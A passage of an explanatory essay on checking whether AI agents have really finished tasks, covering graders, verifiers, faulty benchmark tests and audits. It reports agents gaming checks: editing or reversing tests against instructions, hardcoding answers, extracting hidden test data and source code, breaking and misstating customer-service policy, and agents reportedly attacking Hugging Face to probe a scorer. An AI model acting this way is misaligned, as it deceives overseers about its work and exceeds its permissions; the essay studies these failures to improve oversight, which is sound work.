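| failed | The rubric doesn't fit the work, for example because it contradicts the description | The session becomes idle |
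| interrupted | The caller has interrupted the work | The caller can start a new outcome |

An idle session can therefore mean that the grader accepted the work, rejected every version, or couldn't apply its rubric. If the caller's software marks the task "done" whenever the session becomes idle, it will record rejected work as finished. The caller can't rely on the agent's last message either, because the grader doesn't check anything after the final round.

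To build a completion gate on this service, the caller's software has to read the result and accept only "satisfied". It also has to treat "failed" differently from running out of rounds, because "failed" means someone needs to correct the rubric or the description, while after running out of rounds the work itself may need attention. Output files sometimes appear a few seconds after the session becomes idle, so a program that checks too early might miss them and treat the run as having produced nothing.

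Each extra round gives the agent another chance to fix its work and the grader another chance to pass bad work by mistake. Suppose a grader passes a faulty result 5% of the time, and the agent never fixes the fault. If the grader's errors are independent, the chance of a false pass is 14% over three rounds and 64% over 20. The real increase is probably smaller, because graders are likely to repeat their judgments and their feedback often leads to real repairs, but a pass in round 19 still deserves more suspicion than one in round one.

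Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) claims that agents using Outcomes had a task success rate up to 10 percentage points higher than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on difficult tasks. It also claims improvements of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations. Anthropic ran these tests on a product it sells. The 10-point figure is the best case, and the announcement gives no sample sizes, costs or error rates for the grader. The larger gains on difficult tasks fit Rajasekaran's experience.

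Some customers use the grader to filter work by taste. Anthropic describes a writing tool called Spiral that scores drafts against a publisher's editorial principles and the user's own style, and returns only those that pass. No predicate could do this. The user doesn't have to read the drafts that fail, but might not agree with the grader's choices.

### A press release and a table heading

Readers can check some of the grader's decisions in a published example. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, asked an agent for a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The brief had to cover seven topics and support its claims with exact quotes from no more than six sources. The rubric required the grader to open every cited page, find the quote, and decide whether it supported the claim.

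The grader rejected the first draft for two reasons. The draft discussed demand charges, which are fees based on peak electricity use, without giving a figure. It also cited a news site for the net loss of EVgo, a charging company, although the rubric required an official annual or quarterly report.

The second draft cited a document on the US securities regulator's website. The grader identified the document as a press release the company had filed there and rejected that draft too. The agent then found the annual report, and the third draft passed. The run took about 13 minutes.

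To reject the press release, the grader had to make a fine distinction that a quick human reviewer might have missed. But its final verdict of "satisfied" looks wrong on two of the rubric's conditions. The quote meant to support EVgo's loss is only a table heading that gives the statement's name and dates but not the loss. The rubric also required the company's most recent report. The accepted report covered 2024, and the run took place in May 2026, so EVgo should have filed several newer ones by then. The figure in the brief may be correct for 2024, but someone who read only "satisfied" would assume that the brief met every condition.

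Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders tend to approve everything unless the rubric makes them produce evidence. If a rubric requires only that the brief cover demand charges, the grader can pass any brief with a paragraph on the subject. If it requires a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs, the grader has to look for a number. Writing a good rubric is therefore much like writing a predicate, and the writer needs to know which shortcuts the agent might take.

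### Separation without access, and access without separation

Commercial coding agents also offer completion checks that do less than Outcomes. In Claude Code, a user can type /goal followed by a condition, and a small separate model decides after each turn whether the agent has met it. According to Anthropic, this model can't run commands or open files. It judges only from the transcript, so the condition has to be something the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as a passing test.

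OpenAI's Codex has a command with the same name, but the model doing the work also decides whether the goal is complete. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* says that Codex must compare the goal with evidence such as changed files, test results and logs before marking it complete. OpenAI describes no separate grader, and *The Autonomous Execution Convergence* (2026), a developer's comparison of coding agents, also lists the command as a single-model design.

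| System | Who decides that the work is done | What the decider can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 harness | The coding agent | The running application |
| Anthropic's 2026 harness | A separate evaluator | The running application, the server and the database |
| Outcomes | A new grader in each round | The result, using the same tools as the worker |
| /goal in Claude Code | A small separate model | The conversation |
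| /goal in Codex | The agent doing the work | Files, test results and other evidence |

Claude Code's /goal command uses an evaluator that did not do the work but relies on what the agent has shown it. Under Codex's /goal command, the agent judges its own work but can rerun the tests. Which command accepts less unfinished work probably depends on whether the agent's main problem is missing evidence or reading the evidence it has too generously. Running both rules on the same coding sessions, with a hidden test for each task, would show which problem matters more.

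### Judging a task from fresh screenshots

Graders can also check work in applications that give the operator no access to their data. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TaskVM, a system for agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. In one example, a user wants to postpone a project briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, but a flight booking must stay the same.

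TaskVM keeps a record of the values the user wants, the values the agent must not change, and the values currently on the screen. It accepts the task only if

the screen shows the desired values **and** the protected values are unchanged.

A separate model decides whether the task is done by looking at new screenshots, without seeing the agent's reasoning. It also requires visible evidence that the agent made the requested change. Otherwise, an agent could do nothing and get credit for something that already looked right, such as an old announcement that mentioned the new date.

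The verifier then checks the protected fields. In the example, it would look at the flight booking as well as the calendar. If an agent moved the meeting correctly but also moved the flight by mistake, a check limited to the requested changes would miss the error. But the verifier can compare only fields that someone has listed and that appear on the screen.

The researchers compared TaskVM with an agent that acted directly and one that planned first. All three used GPT-5.6 Sol, and a system that the agents couldn't access scored the results.

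| Measure | TaskVM | Direct agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that met every condition | 21 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Average share of conditions met | 87% | 76% | 74% |
| Total running time | 5.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.9 hours |

TaskVM's lead over the direct agent is only three tasks, which could easily be chance. A second comparison, on 35 matched tasks with a slightly different measure of success, was just as close. TaskVM alone succeeded on five tasks and the direct agent alone on three. TaskVM took 2.2 times as long as the direct agent in the main test, though the extra time covers much more than verification.

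The gap in the average share of conditions is larger, but some of it has little to do with the verifier. Of the three agents, only TaskVM has a command for restoring earlier values. It restored them in four of the six tasks where the scoring tested this, and the other two agents never did.

TaskVM still failed at least one condition in 15 of the 36 tasks. Whether the verifier rejected or passed those 15 matters a great deal to an operator. The main results don't separate the two cases, so they provide little evidence of how accurate the verifier is.

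In a user study, 37 people tried TaskVM and a chat interface while watching recordings of identical agent behavior. They rated their trust at 5.5 on a seven-point scale with TaskVM and 4.4 with the chat interface, but their attempts to correct the agent succeeded in 12 of 35 scored cases with each. The higher trust may be justified if it reflects better controls and an accurate verifier, but if the verifier is often wrong, that trust could lead people to stop checking work that needs it.

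Screenshots also have limits that a better model can't remove. Yang, Pu and colleagues point out that a booking page can show a new date even though the airline hasn't processed the refund. Another window can cover the evidence, and a notification may disappear between screenshots. A verifier that sees only the page would also accept a false success message from a website that saved nothing. An operator who can query the payments table should do that instead. If a supplier offers only a website, reloading the page and reading it again may be the best check available.

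### When the grader and the worker share a model

The grader in Outcomes runs the same model as the worker and has the same tools. In the TaskVM experiments, the verifier, the worker and the other model roles all ran GPT-5.6 Sol. These graders are separate from the worker in that each starts with its own context.

A grader with a separate context doesn't see the worker's reasoning or confident summary, and it isn't bound by the worker's earlier choices. A grader that started fresh might not have repeated the game console agent's mistake of comparing the wrong frames. The fresh judge in the robot tasks also showed that a new look at old evidence can be very useful.

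A separate context can't give the grader abilities or knowledge that the model lacks. If the model tends to misunderstand a request, the worker and the grader may misunderstand it in the same way. They may also share tastes. Rajasekaran notes that an evaluator is still a language model and tends to be generous toward the output of language models. Yang, Pu and colleagues acknowledge that separate contexts don't eliminate correlated failures, in which several of their roles make the same mistake.

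The music program is an example of a limit that Claude and the evaluator shared, since neither could hear the music. Claude could set the tempo, write a melody and add drums, so the evaluator could confirm that the controls worked. Prabaker and Wilson report that people who listened to the result thought the program was well developed but the music was poor. A second evaluator that couldn't hear the music would not have helped.

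Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of bad results come from mistakes that the worker and the grader share, so the grader misses them, and that it catches 90% of the rest. It catches 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, of all bad results. Adding a second grader that runs the same model raises this only to 0.7 × 0.99, or 69%, even if the two graders' other errors are independent. No number of such graders can catch more than 70%. Without the shared mistakes, two graders would catch 99%.

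Using a different model as the grader may reduce the share of mistakes that the grader has in common with the agent. Transluce did something similar when it had an OpenAI model dispute the severe flags that a Claude model had raised. The improvement could be modest, though, because different models may still make some of the same mistakes.

Checking against different evidence can help more than using a different model. In the charging brief, a short program could have tested whether the quote contained the loss figure and rejected the table heading. The grader would then have only had to judge what a program can't, such as whether a passage supports the argument. When programs do every part of the check they can, fewer decisions are exposed to mistakes that the two models share.

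An operator can test how independent a grader is by collecting good and bad results that a person or a reliable program has already judged, then having two graders assess them all, one running the worker's model and the other a different model. The bad results should be the worker's own failures, because planted errors may be easy for both models to see. If both graders catch about the same share of the bad results at the same false alarm rate, the operator has little reason to pay for a second model. If the worker's own model misses many more, its approval is weak evidence that the task is done.

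## Checks that reject correct work or accept work not done

An operator can avoid a lenient grader by using a program to check the work wherever possible, but whoever writes the program can make mistakes. Coding benchmarks offer some of the best evidence of these mistakes, because many models have attempted the same tasks and several groups have since examined the tests.

### Correct fixes that fail the tests

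SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a bug report or feature request and the project's code from before the developers dealt with it. When the agent submits a change, a program runs tests that the agent wasn't shown. Some should pass only if the change solves the problem, and others check whether the rest of the project still works. The change has to pass them all.

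OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 82 of them (59.4%) had tests or descriptions with faults serious enough to make the problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written.

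In one example, a user asked for the diagrams made by pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show the data types written in the code. The developers added a function called get_annotation as part of their solution, and their tests load it by name. The user's request didn't include that name, so an agent that produces correct diagrams with a differently named function fails the tests.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. In another 18.8%, they covered behaviour that the description didn't mention. For instance, one description asked for a single repair to a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

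The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, where overly strict tests are most likely. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that this kind of sample can show how tests go wrong, but that estimating how often they do requires a representative one. By the audit's count, at least 16% of the benchmark is faulty, even if the other 362 problems are all sound.

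A smaller study found that the tests rejected valid work far less often. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers to review 31 rejected patches (proposed code changes) covering 27 of the benchmark's issues. The tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. Because the sample is so small, the true share of such issues could be as high as 19%.

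Faulty tests can also favour agents that have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. An equally capable agent without that memory would probably have failed.

### The replacement had similar faults

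OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each of these with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark's full public set), while the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither count includes any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter didn't flag.

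The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one developer's separate audit of the whole benchmark, which found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. OpenAI's estimate also includes tasks whose tests are too easy to pass, which may explain part of the difference.

Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must pass at least a third of those. Some tests cover so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers considered this the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Models may also pass by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models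 copied solutions from the projects' histories.

These error rates are probably higher than an operator would get from a carefully written predicate for a refund. The developers wrote their tests to confirm one particular change, and the benchmarks reused them to judge any possible solution. But a company that uses its existing test suite to decide whether an agent's task is done is reusing tests in much the same way.

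### Passing a test without doing the task

Suppose an agent has to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and the test tries only 7, 10 and 13. The agent can pass by storing the answers for those three numbers. If it can edit the test, it can change the expected answers instead. Researchers call this reward hacking. The accounting check has the same kind of weakness, because an agent could pass it by deleting every transaction.

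In ordinary tasks, it is hard to measure how often agents pass a check without doing the work, because a passing result doesn't show how the agent got it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this by using tasks that no agent can pass honestly.

1. They started with problems from SWE-bench Verified and used a model to alter the tests. In one version, a single expected result contradicted the description. In the other, the tests contradicted each other.
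2. They ran the altered tests on the original human solution and on unchanged code. If either passed, they discarded the problem. This left 349 problems in each version.
3. They told agents to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. The agents could still read and edit the test files.
4. They counted every pass as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the problems whose tests had one wrong expected result and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of a set of shorter programming problems with one wrong expected result. Claude models usually cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as creating a value that equaled any text, so that two contradictory comparisons would both succeed.

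These rates don't show how often agents cheat when an honest solution exists, and the models date from 2025. Some agents may also have passed because they were confused, not because they were cheating. One agent justified matching a faulty test as "backward compatibility", and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task, though an operator would have the wrong code either way.

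The experiment also shows how false alarms can lead to false passes. When a test rejects all correct work, an agent can close the task only by breaking the rules, so a company using that test would accept work only from agents that cheated.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that agents could complete honestly. They asked agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a small data reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set of tests that combined them. For a database, a visible test might check sorting or grouping alone, while a hidden test would use several features in one query.

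Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, depending on how the researchers organised its attempts. The largest programs tended to have the largest gaps, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In an extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that simply memorised the test inputs.

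The gap is good evidence that the visible tests accept unfinished programs, whether or not the agent cheated. The paper treats the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too strong, because an agent could honestly build every feature and still fail to make them work together.

### Three time horizons from the same runs

METR (2026) had to decide how to count such passes when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

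METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs than in those of any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

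| How METR counts the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given, because the estimate is beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The model did the same work in every row, but changing the rule for what counts as success raised the estimate more than 20-fold. A scorer that checked only the final result would have produced the 270-hour figure.

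Counting these runs as failures is clearly right for deciding whether a task is done, because the model didn't do what the task asked. It is less clearly right for measuring ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks if it hadn't cheated. But leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the longer tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Even the 11.3-hour estimate depends on how well METR detected cheating, because any cheating run it missed still counts as a success. Other evidence led METR to believe the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

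In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked.

### The right result, but the wrong procedure

A check of the environment state can also accept work that broke the rules. An airline's database might show the refund the customer asked for, even though the agent gave false information about the refund policy.

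*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for such cases in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. GPT-5 judged each run after reading it along with the company's policy. It checked whether the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, done what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

| Model | Retail: passed the benchmark | Retail: also met all six conditions | Airline: passed the benchmark | Airline: also met all six conditions |
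|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of the successes involved at least one breach. The researchers call these corrupt successes. Advani points out that they are the reverse of false successes, because the check passes even though the agent did something wrong. Advani's figures count them as true successes. If 27% of the retail successes in Advani's study had a breach, only about 64% of the "done" reports, instead of 88%, would come from runs that reached the right state and followed the rules. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different models and benchmark versions.

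The 27% to 78% range includes breaches of very different severity, because misstating a policy counts the same as taking a forbidden action. In GPT-5's airline runs, about 35% of the errors were actions that broke policy, and about 30% were false statements about the policy. A forbidden action could mean that the airline paid a refund it should not have, while a false statement might only require a correction.

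The researchers read all 131 airline cases that the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. This does not show how many breaches the judge missed. The same review also found faults in the benchmark, including database checks that penalised legitimate ways of handling a request.

### Hiding tests and adding more

The most direct defence against test gaming is to hide the tests. When Zhong and colleagues did this, cheating fell to almost zero, but the agents solved fewer of the original problems. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored their performance on those problems, but they could still write code that worked only for the tested cases.

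Hiding the tests also makes false alarms more likely. An agent that could read pylint's tests would know to name its function get_annotation. Zhao and colleagues avoid most of this problem by basing their hidden tests only on requirements in the written specification. They also confirm that a working reference program passes both the hidden and the visible tests. This requires a second test suite for every task, with an average of 93 hidden tests in addition to 59 visible ones.

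The tests also have to stay hidden. GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about a hidden test suite through its intermediate submissions, so an operator should limit what rejected attempts can reveal about the tests. Changing the test values for each attempt makes memorised answers useless, but it doesn't help if the tests leave out a requirement.

Adding tests can fill such gaps. *SWE-ABS* (2026) does this for SWE-bench. It first writes tests for code that a fix affects but the existing tests never run. It then creates plausible but wrong solutions that pass the existing tests, and writes further tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

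*Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that 53 of the 500 tasks had problematic added tests, which the researchers revised or removed before counting the rejected patches. The review recommends measuring how much valid work a stronger test still accepts, as well as how much faulty work it catches. Otherwise, an operator could mistake an increase in rejected valid work for a decrease in accepted faulty work.

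### Looking beyond the requested result

Another defence is to check for side effects, such as missing transactions in the accounts or edited test files in a code repair. This usually takes few resources, but somebody has to list the allowed changes. If the list is too short, the check will reject legitimate work, as some of tau-bench's database checks did. The check also can't detect a breach that doesn't change the environment state, such as telling a customer the wrong policy.

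A model can check the record of the run for those breaches. The two Claude models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the shorter programming problems, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench problems. Such a monitor can find cases for a person to examine, but if it flags nothing, that is weak evidence that the agent followed the rules.

### What human review can add

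People can notice requirements that a test doesn't check. In METR's study, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the SWE-bench tests. METR estimates that maintainers would not have merged about half of the passing patches into their projects.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others for not fixing the problem or for breaking other code, so the rejections don't show that half of the passes were false. Unlike human developers, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents might do better.

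Human reviewers make mistakes and disagree too. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches without knowing who had written them, and accepted only 68%, even though the projects had already merged all of them. METR adjusted its estimate for this. An operator who treated one rejection as proof of bad work would often be wrong, so important disagreements need a second reviewer.

Human review is also expensive, so people usually review only a sample of tasks. Reviewers can use the sample to estimate how often the check is wrong, but this doesn't correct the mistakes in the other tasks.

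### Auditing the check

The evidence in this section is a good reason to test an outside check before trusting it, but a much weaker reason to trust the agent's report instead. A bad test can reject a correct fix, but that doesn't make the agent's report any better at separating correct fixes from incorrect ones. Checks also have the advantage that once an operator repairs a faulty one, every later task benefits.

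An operator can start auditing a check before putting it into use by running it on several different correct solutions, an untouched environment, and deliberately incomplete work. The check should accept the correct solutions and reject the rest. Zhong and colleagues ran a simple test with the original solution and unchanged code, and as a result discarded 8.8% of their problems with one wrong result and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests.

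After that, the operator should sample both accepted and rejected work. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified focused on problems that a model often failed, so it was well suited to finding tests that reject correct work but could easily miss tests that were too lenient. METR's maintainers mostly reviewed patches that had passed, which is better for finding bad patches that the tests accepted.

Thorough audits take a lot of work. Reviewing each of the 138 problems six times takes at least 828 reviews, and reviewing each of the 286 flagged SWE-Bench Pro tasks five times takes 1,430. AI agents can do some of the reviewing, but OpenAI's agent-assisted review found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did.

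Auditors can also miss faults. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts reviewed each candidate problem to remove those with unfair tests, yet at least 82 faulty problems remained. Auditing can't remove every error, but a check that controls thousands of refunds deserves more auditing than one that runs twice a year.

### When the agent disputes a rejection

An agent may be the first to notice that a check is wrong. In one of the impossible tasks, a test required two references to the same Python class to be different, which can't be true. Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly explained the problem in a comment, then reversed the test's condition even though its instructions said not to modify the tests. It should have reported the problem and left the test alone.

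Zhong and colleagues let agents that found an error in the task stop and ask for a person to intervene. On the problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option slightly reduced the agents' scores on the original problems. Every altered task had a faulty test, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would object to sound tests.

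Objections to a check's rejections deserve more attention as agents improve, because a larger share of those rejections are mistakes. Suppose a check rejects 90% of bad work and 10% of good work. If an agent does half its tasks correctly, one rejection in ten is a mistake. If it does 90% of them correctly, half of the rejections are mistakes. This also helps explain why OpenAI found so many faulty tests by looking at the problems a strong model kept failing.

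An objection is still a statement by the agent, and an agent could learn to object whenever it fails, so an objection should lead to a review while the task stays open. The most useful objections are those a reviewer can verify without trusting the agent. A reviewer can confirm in a minute that "the tests require a function name that isn't in the description", but has little to work with if the agent only says "the tests are unreasonable".

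*Coati*'s false alarm would have been easy to resolve this way, because the agent could have pointed out that the six items didn't fit on one screen. If an objection is right, the operator should correct the check and rerun it on the other tasks it rejected, because some of those may also have been done.
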